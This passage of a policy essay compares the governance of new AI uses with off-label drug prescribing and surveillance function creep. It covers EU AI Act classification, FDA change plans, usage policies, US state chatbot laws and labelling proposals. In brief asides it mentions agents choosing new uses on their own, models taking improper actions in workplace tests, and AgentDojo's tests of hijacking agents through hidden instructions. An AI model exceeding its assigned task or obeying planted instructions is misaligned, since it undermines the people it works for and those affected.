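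Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. If this presumption applied here, the chatbot company would have the provider's duties and the retailer would be a deployer.

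| Situation | Who is probably the provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's maker advertises it for recruitment | The chatbot's maker |
| The maker clearly excludes hiring, and the retailer builds a ranking tool on the chatbot | The retailer |
| The retailer's staff use the chatbot to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |
| The retailer uses it only to convert CVs into one file format | Nobody, because the task is merely preparatory |

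*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups object that the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose ones. Their objection has merit, because a chatbot company would have to exclude hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and every other listed use in all its materials, or comply with the rules for those uses. But without a rule like this, a company could win customers by advertising recruitment features while its terms of service made those customers responsible for the consequences. The FDA has long dealt with the same tactic by looking at everything a drug company says and does. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

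### When staff change the use themselves

The retailer in the example decided to build a ranking tool. Often, though, a personnel officer just pastes CVs into an assistant that the company bought for all its staff. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who calls Article 25 a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. In the article's example, an employee uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to filter applications even though Microsoft forbids it.

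The Commission's draft treats sorting applicants' degrees into standard categories as preparatory, but scoring applicants for suitability as high-risk, even if a recruiter can overrule the score. DLA Piper points out that a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several tools, because the test is whether the whole arrangement materially influences the decision.

A summary is harder to classify. If the assistant shortens a CV and leaves out the only job that matches the vacancy, that omission may determine whether the applicant gets an interview, even though the assistant hasn't scored anyone. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risks. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a higher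 threshold for their customers. Still, a low threshold would create a practical difficulty, because an employer may not know what its staff paste into a chatbot.

An agent can also take on a new use without anyone choosing it. A shop manager might ask an agent to "fill the vacancy in Lyon", and the agent might decide on its own to rank the applicants. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody changed the system's purpose, and Schnurr concludes that it fits cases like this poorly.

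### Updates and other modifications

For a system that is already high-risk, the important term is "substantial modification". It means a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

Schnurr gives the example of a tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It's less clear whether it would be one if the department only extended the tool to all job roles, retrained it on the past year's applications or lowered the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaced the underlying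 model with a newer one.

What the rules require depends partly on how broadly the provider drew its first assessment. If the vendor assessed the tool for every retail job, using it to choose warehouse managers doesn't count as a change. Providers therefore have a reason to describe the scope as widely as they can. A wide scope would do no harm if their tests covered all of it, but, as with broad purposes in data protection law, widening the description is easier than collecting the evidence to support it.

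A system can also become less reliable when nobody has modified it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm program now receives scores that mean something slightly different, and may miss patients it would have caught before. The second program hasn't changed, and the update to the first probably isn't a substantial modification because the vendor had planned it.

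### Duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside such systems. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

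These duties depend on a model's abilities and the amount of computation used to train it, not on what people do with it. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a model that can generate language, images or audio normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes systemic risk. Wang and colleagues argue that such thresholds are easy to measure but a poor guide to harm, and that regulators should focus on uses and their effects.

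The difference is clearest when a company adapts a model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's test, under which a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. Training the model further on a million CVs might take about 10²¹, a ten-thousandth of that threshold. The retailer could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system by turning a chatbot into a recruitment tool, while staying far below the threshold for becoming a model provider.

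It isn't always obvious whether a problem lies in the model or in the system built around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found that laws and standards define "model" and "system" inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell who owes which duty. They cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because the parts they had added led the model to generate the material.

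A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives model providers more detailed guidance. Its safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and must update the report if their reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. One example in the code is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Such a change triggers re-evaluation only for systemic risks. If many employers suddenly began ranking job applicants with a chatbot, the provider probably wouldn't have to update its report.

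The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk within the organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only official standards can do that, and the Commission hadn't yet requested any for these models as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

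### What applies in December 2026

Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI uses don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Council finally approved in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, including emotion recognition at work | February 2025 |
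| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Chatbots must make clear that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI "nudification" and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

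A retailer that ranks applicants with a chatbot today therefore has none of the Act's high-risk duties, though discrimination laws and the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions still apply. The retailer may remain exempt even after those duties start, because the Act covers high-risk systems put into service before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Because that clause refers to design, it's uncertain how it would apply if someone put an older system to a new use without altering it.

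One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Companies can reasonably object to having to meet requirements that nobody has yet spelled out. In the meantime, applicants have no right under the Act to learn that a chatbot ranked them.

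### Medical devices with a change plan

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. As with drugs, the agency reviews a device for a stated use. A manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

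That process fits poorly with software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve certain changes in advance, as part of a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

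For example, the manufacturer of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might expect to retrain it for scanners from two more companies. The plan would specify which scans the manufacturer will collect, how it will keep the test scans separate from the training scans, and how many strokes the new version has to catch. The manufacturer can release the new version without another application if it passes, but otherwise has to keep the old one.

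Changes made under the plan have to stay within the device's intended use, so the manufacturer can't use it to turn the stroke program into a tumour detector. Change plans make updates faster, but a new medical purpose still requires a new review. The manufacturer also has to know in advance what it wants to change, so the plans offer little help with uses that customers invent.

A general chatbot mostly falls outside this system because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis, even if people use it that way. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the product wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's 2021 rule on intended use covers devices as well as drugs, so the agency won't treat OpenAI as intending a medical use solely because the company knows people ask ChatGPT about their health.

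A general chatbot like ChatGPT doesn't need FDA review to tell millions of people whether a rash is dangerous, but that would change if OpenAI advertised it for that purpose. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can check the reasons for its advice, but the exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. A small company with a modest diagnostic app may therefore need FDA review to answer the same question.

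### Usage policies, system cards and licences

Where the law leaves a gap, companies set their own limits. A provider's usage policy is the part of its contract that lists forbidden and restricted uses, while a system card reports what the provider tested before release. Different teams write these documents for different purposes, so they don't necessarily cover the same uses.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, and the usage policy it published that October show how far apart they can be.

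| Use | Usage policy | Evidence in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a patient medical advice | Tailored advice only with appropriate involvement of a licensed professional | Scores on HealthBench, a test made of realistic health conversations |
| Ranking job applicants | No automated high-stakes decisions about employment without human review | No test of ranking; a question-answering test for social stereotypes |
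| Helping to make a biological weapon | Forbidden | Extensive tests |

The evidence is thinnest for hiring, which the policy allows as long as a person reviews the decision. A recruiter who looks over the chatbot's shortlist satisfies the policy, but has no test results showing whether the model ranks older applicants fairly. The stereotype test doesn't show this, since a model can answer questions about stereotypes well and still prefer CVs written in a certain style. Human review also wouldn't take the system out of the EU's high-risk class.

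OpenAI's tests have since moved closer to office work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the company's newest models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model did. This is useful evidence about how an agent behaves with wider permissions, but it doesn't show whether a shortlist is fair.

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can enforce its usage policy by watching for violations and closing accounts. A provider that releases a model for download has only the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 incorporates a policy that forbids uses such as the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, and anyone who breaks the terms can lose the right to use the model. But Meta doesn't see the requests people send to downloaded copies, so it would usually have to learn of a violation from somebody else. Other developers don't try to limit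 uses at all. Alibaba, for example, released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of forbidden uses.

The retailer can't avoid the AI Act by downloading a free model. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless somebody puts them into service as high-risk systems.

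### State laws on companions and therapy

American states have started to regulate some of the personal uses that grew after chatbots became popular. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but can't let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Earlier that summer, Nevada barred companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care.

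California took a different approach in SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", defined to include systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

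California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid it by calling its product a productivity assistant. But it excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT probably falls under the law even though relationships and personal reflection make up a small share of its messages. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines note that the AI Act doesn't specifically class text-based companions as high-risk, although a companion that reads emotions from a user's voice might be.

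A law based on capability covers uses that the company never intended, but it also covers many products that hardly anyone uses that way. The Illinois law is narrower, but it leaves unclear when a conversation becomes therapy. It clearly covers a company that advertises an "AI therapist," but it's much less clear that anybody has offered therapy when someone tells a general chatbot about a divorce every night for a month.

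### The states sue OpenAI

States can also act without a law about chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

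OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts haven't yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The suits are partly about what OpenAI told the public, much as American rules on drug promotion govern what manufacturers tell doctors. But ChatGPT has no equivalent of a drug label that a court could check those claims against. A general assurance that a product is safe could also reasonably lead a parent to think it's safe for whatever a child is likely to ask.

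### Can a developer hold a customer to a limit?

A usage policy is only as effective as the provider's ability to enforce it. Anthropic sought assurances that one of its customers, the US military, wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

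Two courts ruled in opposite ways on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

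The courts ruled on the government's response to Anthropic, not on whether a usage policy is a binding contract. An ordinary customer that breaks a usage policy can still lose its account. But the appeals ruling creates a problem for any company that wants to enforce limits on a government. Enforcing a limit after a sale usually requires some control over the model, such as the power to monitor requests or change how the model responds, and the majority treated such control as a reason to distrust the supplier.

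A developer could give up control and rely on the contract alone, but it might never find out about a violation, especially if the work is secret. It could also refuse to sell, but that works only until the customer finds another supplier or downloads a model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

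## Which changes in AI use resemble off-label use, and which resemble function creep?

People who see a new AI use as off-label prescribing will tend to favour rules about what sellers claim, like the FDA's, while those who see it as function creep will want rules about the use itself, such as the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. Some AI uses fit one of these comparisons fairly well, and others fit neither.

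### The two fields compared

| | Off-label use | Function creep |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the new use?** | A doctor, usually for one patient at a time | Whoever runs the system, such as an employer or a police force |
| **Did the person at risk agree?** | To the treatment, but often without knowing it was off-label | Usually not |
| **Who else does it affect?** | Few people directly | Everyone in the database, and sometimes people outside it |
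| **How visible is the change?** | The doctor usually knows, but prescription records often don't show it | Each step may be public, but people miss the overall change |
| **How easily can someone undo it?** | The doctor can stop the drug, though some harm is permanent | With difficulty, once an organisation relies on it |
| **What does the law control?** | In the United States, mainly the seller's claims | In the EU, mainly the use itself |

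The biggest difference is who bears the risk. A patient who takes a heart drug for stage fright gets both the benefit and the side effects, so the patient and the doctor can weigh them against each other. A driver whose toll records end up in a police search benefits little from the search and might mistakenly become a suspect.

Medicine often values new uses because companies can't test a drug for every condition before approval. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* calls off-label prescribing a pathway for clinical innovation for this reason, but it also describes the harm caused by tiagabine, which the FDA had approved as an add-on to other epilepsy drugs. Off-label uses grew from 20 percent of the total in 1998 to 94 percent in 2004, and the drug turned out to cause seizures when doctors made it the sole or main treatment. Asking patients for permission wouldn't have prevented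 those seizures, because doctors would still have lacked the evidence they needed.

Patients can also agree to take a drug without knowing that its use is off-label. In *Patterns and Predictors of Off-Label Drug Prescribing in Psychiatric Practice*, a small interview study, most prescribers said they didn't tell patients this. One told patients only that they were "trying something different".

With function creep, evidence that the new use works isn't enough to justify it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which hospital researchers train a model to detect depression from the voices of patients who volunteered to help improve psychiatric care. An insurer then obtains the model and uses it on people who phone to apply for cover. A more accurate model would make this worse, because the insurer could turn away more people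 with depression. The applicants had no part in the original research, and they can hardly refuse the voice analysis if they want insurance. For these reasons, scholars of surveillance ask for fresh permission for the new use.

Reuse can still be valuable, even when no doctor is involved. Kornweitz describes researchers who repurposed a medical system that scored patients' health risks. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending to measure need. Kornweitz calls this a deliberate use of function creep, and the reuse served the patients whom the system had disadvantaged.

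### Four AI uses on the same six points

| | Chatbot for emotional support | Doctor consulting a consumer chatbot | Agent with wider permissions | Police choosing whom to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses?** | The user | The doctor | The user or their employer | The police |
| **Did the person at risk agree?** | Yes, perhaps without knowing the limits | Often not | Often not, if it's a customer or supplier | No |
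| **Who else does it affect?** | Family and friends | Other patients, if the error recurs | Anyone the agent writes to or pays | Relatives and neighbours |
| **How visible is it?** | To the user, and perhaps the provider | To the doctor, but rarely the hospital | In the settings and logs | To a few officers |
| **How easily can someone undo it?** | The user can stop, but may have come to rely on it | The doctor can stop, but treatment may be irreversible | Permissions are easy to withdraw, actions less so | With difficulty, once the force relies on it |
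| **What does the law control?** | Mainly claims, though some US states regulate the chatbot too | Claims, plus the doctor's standard of care | Often neither, unless the task is high-risk | The use, with wide police exceptions |
| **Nearest comparison** | Off-label use without a doctor | Off-label use | Neither | Function creep |

### Emotional support and medical advice

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use general chatbots for their mental health, calls the practice off-label because OpenAI and Microsoft say their products aren't mental health services. The comparison fits because the user hopes to benefit and bears most of the risk. But no doctor is involved, so the practice is more like taking a friend's leftover sleeping pills. Besides prescribing drugs, doctors can notice when a patient needs other help. In research the study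 cites, ChatGPT answered mental health questions very accurately, but only 33 percent of its answers referred people to professional resources.

Some companies act like a drug maker that hints at an unapproved use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes products that stay in the lightly regulated "wellness" category while their makers advertise "clinical-grade AI" or "therapeutic support". Rules on marketing claims suit these products well but do little about a general chatbot whose maker never mentions therapy.

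The same conversations could also lead to function creep. If a company started using them to choose advertisements, users could fairly object that they had never agreed to that use, even if the chatbot had given them good advice.

A doctor's use of a consumer chatbot seems closer to off-label prescribing than to function creep, because a trained person makes the choice for a particular patient. But an off-label drug has passed a review for another use, so doctors know its usual doses and common side effects. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aren't certified as medical devices in Europe. Relying on one for a diagnosis is in that respect more like prescribing an unapproved drug.

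A chatbot's use can also expand without the doctor planning it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two popular models in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. Both readily produced the kind of advice that needs FDA authorisation, even when instructed to stay within the agency's guidance. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

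The problem could arise even with a specialised medical product. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that reads chest X-rays to help family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. A doctor who asks it to rule out a lung abscess is using it as a tool for lung disease in general.

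Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, reply that this is "not uncharted territory", because regulators already deal with off-label use. They accept that language models have a wider range of abilities, and that it is harder to separate what a model can do from what it is for. Another difference is that a doctor who prescribes a heart drug for stage fright probably knows the use is off-label, but one who rewords a question may not notice that the use has changed. In that respect the X-ray example resembles function creep.

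### An agent that no longer needs approval

Suppose a company's accounts department has an agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve. After three months without a serious mistake, the manager lets it send payments by itself.

The closest match to this change is Sweden's 2015 surveillance reform, which kept the purpose of a police power but lowered the standard of evidence for using it. The agent's purpose is also unchanged, since it is still paying the company's bills, whereas function creep would involve a new purpose. Off-label use is a better parallel than function creep because it includes giving a higher dose for the same illness, but in that case the patient takes the extra dose. Here a supplier could lose money without having agreed to anything. The manager can withdraw the permission in seconds but may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

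The three good months are evidence of how the agent performs when a clerk checks its work. If the clerk quietly corrected a wrong account number every week, the agent is less reliable on its own than its record suggests.

Published tests of agents have a similar limit. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) discusses several such tests, including AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The tools, permissions and users in these tests may differ from those in a company's product, so the company can't assume the results apply to it.

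### A general model in a police force

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) lists drafting reports, sorting incoming demand and summarising intelligence among the proposed uses of general-purpose AI in policing. Suppose a force buys a model to summarise incident reports, and a detective then asks it which of the 200 people named in them deserve a closer look. The force needs no new software for this, and Relins and Birks describe the marginal cost of a new application as "the cost of writing a prompt".

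This case matches function creep on most of the six points. The police choose the use, and the 200 people don't know about it. Relins and Birks warn that a force would find it hard to give up the technology once staff depend on it and leaders have publicly promised savings. Each step may also look harmless. For example, summarizing an incident seems like clerical help, but a supervisor may then rely on the summary to decide whether to act on a concern about someone's safety.

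This case also needs the kind of evidence expected in medicine. When the Danish police extended their DNA database to burglaries, they were using an established laboratory method. But with the incident reports, the force would have no measured error rate for the model's choices. Parliament could authorise the practice without anyone knowing whether it works. Even if a trial showed that it works, the trial itself would not have to give the 200 people any say.

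Relins and Birks doubt that human review would solve the problem. They argue that an officer can compare a risk score with other facts about a case, but could verify a long analysis only by redoing it. That is somewhat overstated. An officer can quickly check whether a report supports a statement in the analysis, but would need much longer to find out whether the analysis left out a report that clears someone.

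### Where both comparisons break down

American law leaves off-label choices to doctors, who are trained, owe a duty to the patient and can lose their licence. Most chatbot users have nobody in that role. Function creep is no better as a model here. The rule against it, purpose limitation, protects people from organisations that hold their data, but a chatbot user often both chooses the new use and bears the risk.

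General-purpose models also lack anything like a drug's narrow label or a police database's stated purpose. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on an eye. The European Commission's draft guidelines would reduce this difference by presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk.

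Drugs mostly stay the same after approval, so evidence about them can build up over many years. The results of the propranolol trial applied to the same drug that doctors had been giving babies for years. A provider may replace a chatbot's model several times in such a period, and even small differences can matter. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) cites research in which minor changes to prompt wording changed results on the same benchmark. But a provider can also correct a hosted model for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while a drug company can't change the pills people already have at home.

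Finally, one model can serve millions of people at once. Doctors make different mistakes, so a bad idea usually takes time to spread between practices. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that organisations can build the same AI component into many products and workflows, where one unsupported assumption causes the same failure repeatedly.

Even rare errors add up at scale. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, ChatGPT's roughly 50 million daily messages about relationships and personal reflection would lead to about 5,000 harmful answers a day. A provider could notice a pattern like this much sooner than any single doctor could, but only if it examines its records.

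### Does a general-purpose model have any out-of-scope uses?

A developer could object that its model is meant for any task people can describe, so no use is out of scope, just as nobody calls it off-label use to plan wedding seating on a spreadsheet. Reynolds also cites evidence that abilities go together. In a study of 591 models and 12 tests, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

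The objection is fair in that "off-label" is an odd term for a product without a label. But a use is out of scope if the evaluation didn't cover it, however broad the model's declared purpose. Developers test even the most general model on a finite number of tasks, under particular conditions.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. That fits the theory that all emeralds are green, but it also fits the strange theory that emeralds are green if first examined by today and blue otherwise. The two theories predict different colors for the next emerald examined after today.

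Similarly, a model that passes tests in law, maths and coding may be generally capable, or it may do well only when the questions look familiar, the tasks are short and there are no tools to use. Both explanations fit the scores, and testers can't tell which is right by adding more questions of the same kind. They have to vary the conditions that might matter, such as how familiar the questions are, how long the tasks are and whether the model has to use tools.

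Such an inference has failed in legal research. Companies advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) because the tools looked up real sources. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

How closely abilities correlate can also change. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single common factor explained 92 percent of the variation in scores in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent after reasoning models arrived. Ability tests are also of little help in predicting how a model will treat people. Another study ranked models by their answers to psychological questionnaires and by their behaviour in matching tasks, and the two rankings ran in opposite directions for sexism and racism.

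Taken too far, this reply would make every new prompt an out-of-scope use, because no tester has typed exactly those words. Reynolds avoids that by allowing limited generalisation. If testers fairly sampled 500 questions about cough medicine from those people really ask, the results are good evidence of how the model will answer the next one, but poor evidence of how it will behave in a six-week conversation with someone who is becoming dependent on the medicine. The conversation's length and the user's condition could both change the model's behaviour.

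The developer's objection can also support assessing each use separately. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that there is no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every environment. It argues that without defined operating conditions, a general model has too many risks to assess, so someone has to assess each intended use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because a model can't be safe in isolation. A company could still show that a general model is safe enough for a particular job. But a developer that says its model has unlimited scope can't also claim that a finite set of tests has shown it to be safe for everything.

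The developer may still have a good excuse for not testing a particular use. Wang and colleagues explain that the law is generally reluctant to hold makers of general-purpose products liable for harms they couldn't foresee. A telephone company, for example, isn't liable for crimes people plan by phone. But being unable to foresee a use provides no evidence about it. Reynolds concludes that a developer who can't anticipate how a hospital or law firm will use a model must claim less about what its tests show.

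## What could AI governance borrow from each field?

A US drug company can't decide for itself how much to claim about a use it hasn't tested. Since at least 2017, people have called for a regulator with similar powers over AI, usually calling it "an FDA for AI". AI governance could borrow a different tool from surveillance law, a limit on the purposes for which anyone may use a trained model.

### An "FDA for AI"

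The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes one of the more detailed proposals. After interviewing 20 experts, the institute compared foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommended requiring developers to get approval before releasing a foundation model, and requiring a second approval for some high-risk products built on it.

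The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more sceptical. The institute asked a group that included doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials whether AI needs its own FDA, and many answered "No, at least not in that exact form". It concluded that the FDA's methods suit a finished application better than the model inside it. A regulator can check whether a program that reads chest X-rays finds tumours, but it can't check a general model in the same way because nobody knows all of its uses in advance.

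Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that approval also requires a stable product. But a company that licenses an AI model may retrain it or connect it to other software, and it's hard to say when the result becomes a new product. Carpenter and Ezell don't consider the problem permanent, since both the industry and its testing methods may change.

The Ada Lovelace Institute later studied evaluations of foundation models and found that they aren't enough to show whether products built on the models are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. An approval process that relied on those evaluations would have the same weakness. But many of the FDA's other tools don't depend on approving the model, and governments could adopt them separately.

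### Limits on what sellers may claim

The simplest rule to borrow is that a company may advertise an AI product only for uses it has tested. *Striking a Balance*, an article on AI health products, sets out a table of "permitted claims". The type of study a company has done determines which benefits it may advertise, and the product's training data determines which groups of people the claims may cover. Under a similar rule for hiring software, a vendor that had tested its product only for shop jobs, by comparing its shortlists with those of experienced recruiters, could advertise it for shop jobs but not for nursing.

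The United States could start without a new agency. The AI Now Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can already ask AI companies for the evidence behind their public claims.

But companies selling general-purpose products make few specific claims, so there may be nothing to check. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* notes that vague claims can also keep a health chatbot outside the rules for medical devices. A regulator could treat a very broad claim as a claim about every use it covers, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do for high-risk systems.

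American free-speech law makes a ban on claims risky. Requiring a statement, such as "We have not tested this product on job applications", might be easier to defend. The AI Now Institute describes a more lenient Supreme Court test for rules that require companies to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information. Vanda's lawsuit over the FDA's disclaimer shows that companies may dispute what counts as factual.

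### Responsible-use labels

In 2024 Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed that AI systems in healthcare carry labels like those on prescription drugs. *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Eva, 2024) lists the label's eight parts: approved usage, unapproved usage, potential side effects, warnings and precautions, use in specific populations, adverse reactions, completed studies, and the algorithm's "ingredients".

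Ghassemi says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that a label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. A hospital would want to know whether the training data came from the pandemic, when medical practice was unusual, and whether it came from a population similar to its own. For a flexible model, the manner of use matters more. Suppose a developer has tested a model that reads clinical notes and suggests billing codes. The label could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions. It should also state that deciding which patients see a specialist is an unapproved use, even though the model could do it.

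This resembles a model card, but Ghassemi also wants somebody to validate the label before anyone uses the system. In American healthcare, that could be an agency of the health department, which had already proposed "nutrition labels" for medical AI, according to GZERO Media's *Slapping nutrition labels on AI for your health*. Ghassemi also expects mandatory publication to change what developers do, because nobody would want to admit training a model only on conversations with men.

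The person at risk may never see the label. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, such as hospitals and employers, from its subjects, the people they use it on. A patient who didn't get a referral has no reason to look up the billing software's label, and couldn't do much about it anyway.

But the label is meant for adopters as well as patients. In the passage that Eva quotes, Ghassemi and Nsoesie say it makes adopters consider how their use deviates from the label and "forces them to take responsibility". That will be true only if a court, insurer or regulator holds hospitals accountable for ignoring the label. Courts already use drug labels this way in malpractice cases. An AI label would serve this purpose better if it separated uses that went badly in tests from uses that nobody has tested, because a hospital that ignores a known failure is more clearly at fault.

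### Graded lists of common uses

Each hospital considering whether to let doctors draft discharge letters with a chatbot has to search for the evidence itself. A shared list of uses, modelled on the drug compendia that American insurers consult, could save them the work. Each entry would name the task, the users, the model version and the strength of the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends something similar, in which existing regulators in each sector would review and approve sets of uses according to their risk. For example, a health regulator might approve a chatbot for drafting letters that a doctor checks, but not for choosing doses that nobody checks.

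Providers replace their models so often that the list might always describe models that hospitals no longer use. Carpenter and Ezell make a related point about pooling data. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same product, whereas two hospitals with the "same" chatbot may have set it up differently. The list's editors could partly address both problems by grading results higher if they held across several versions and hospitals, since those results are more likely to hold after the next update than a result from a single version.

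Someone also has to act on a list. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence in medicine, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug even after the FDA has approved it. AI has few equivalents so far. Companies that insure hospitals and law firms against negligence claims could become one by charging more to cover AI uses that lack good evidence.

### Paying for tests of uses that already exist

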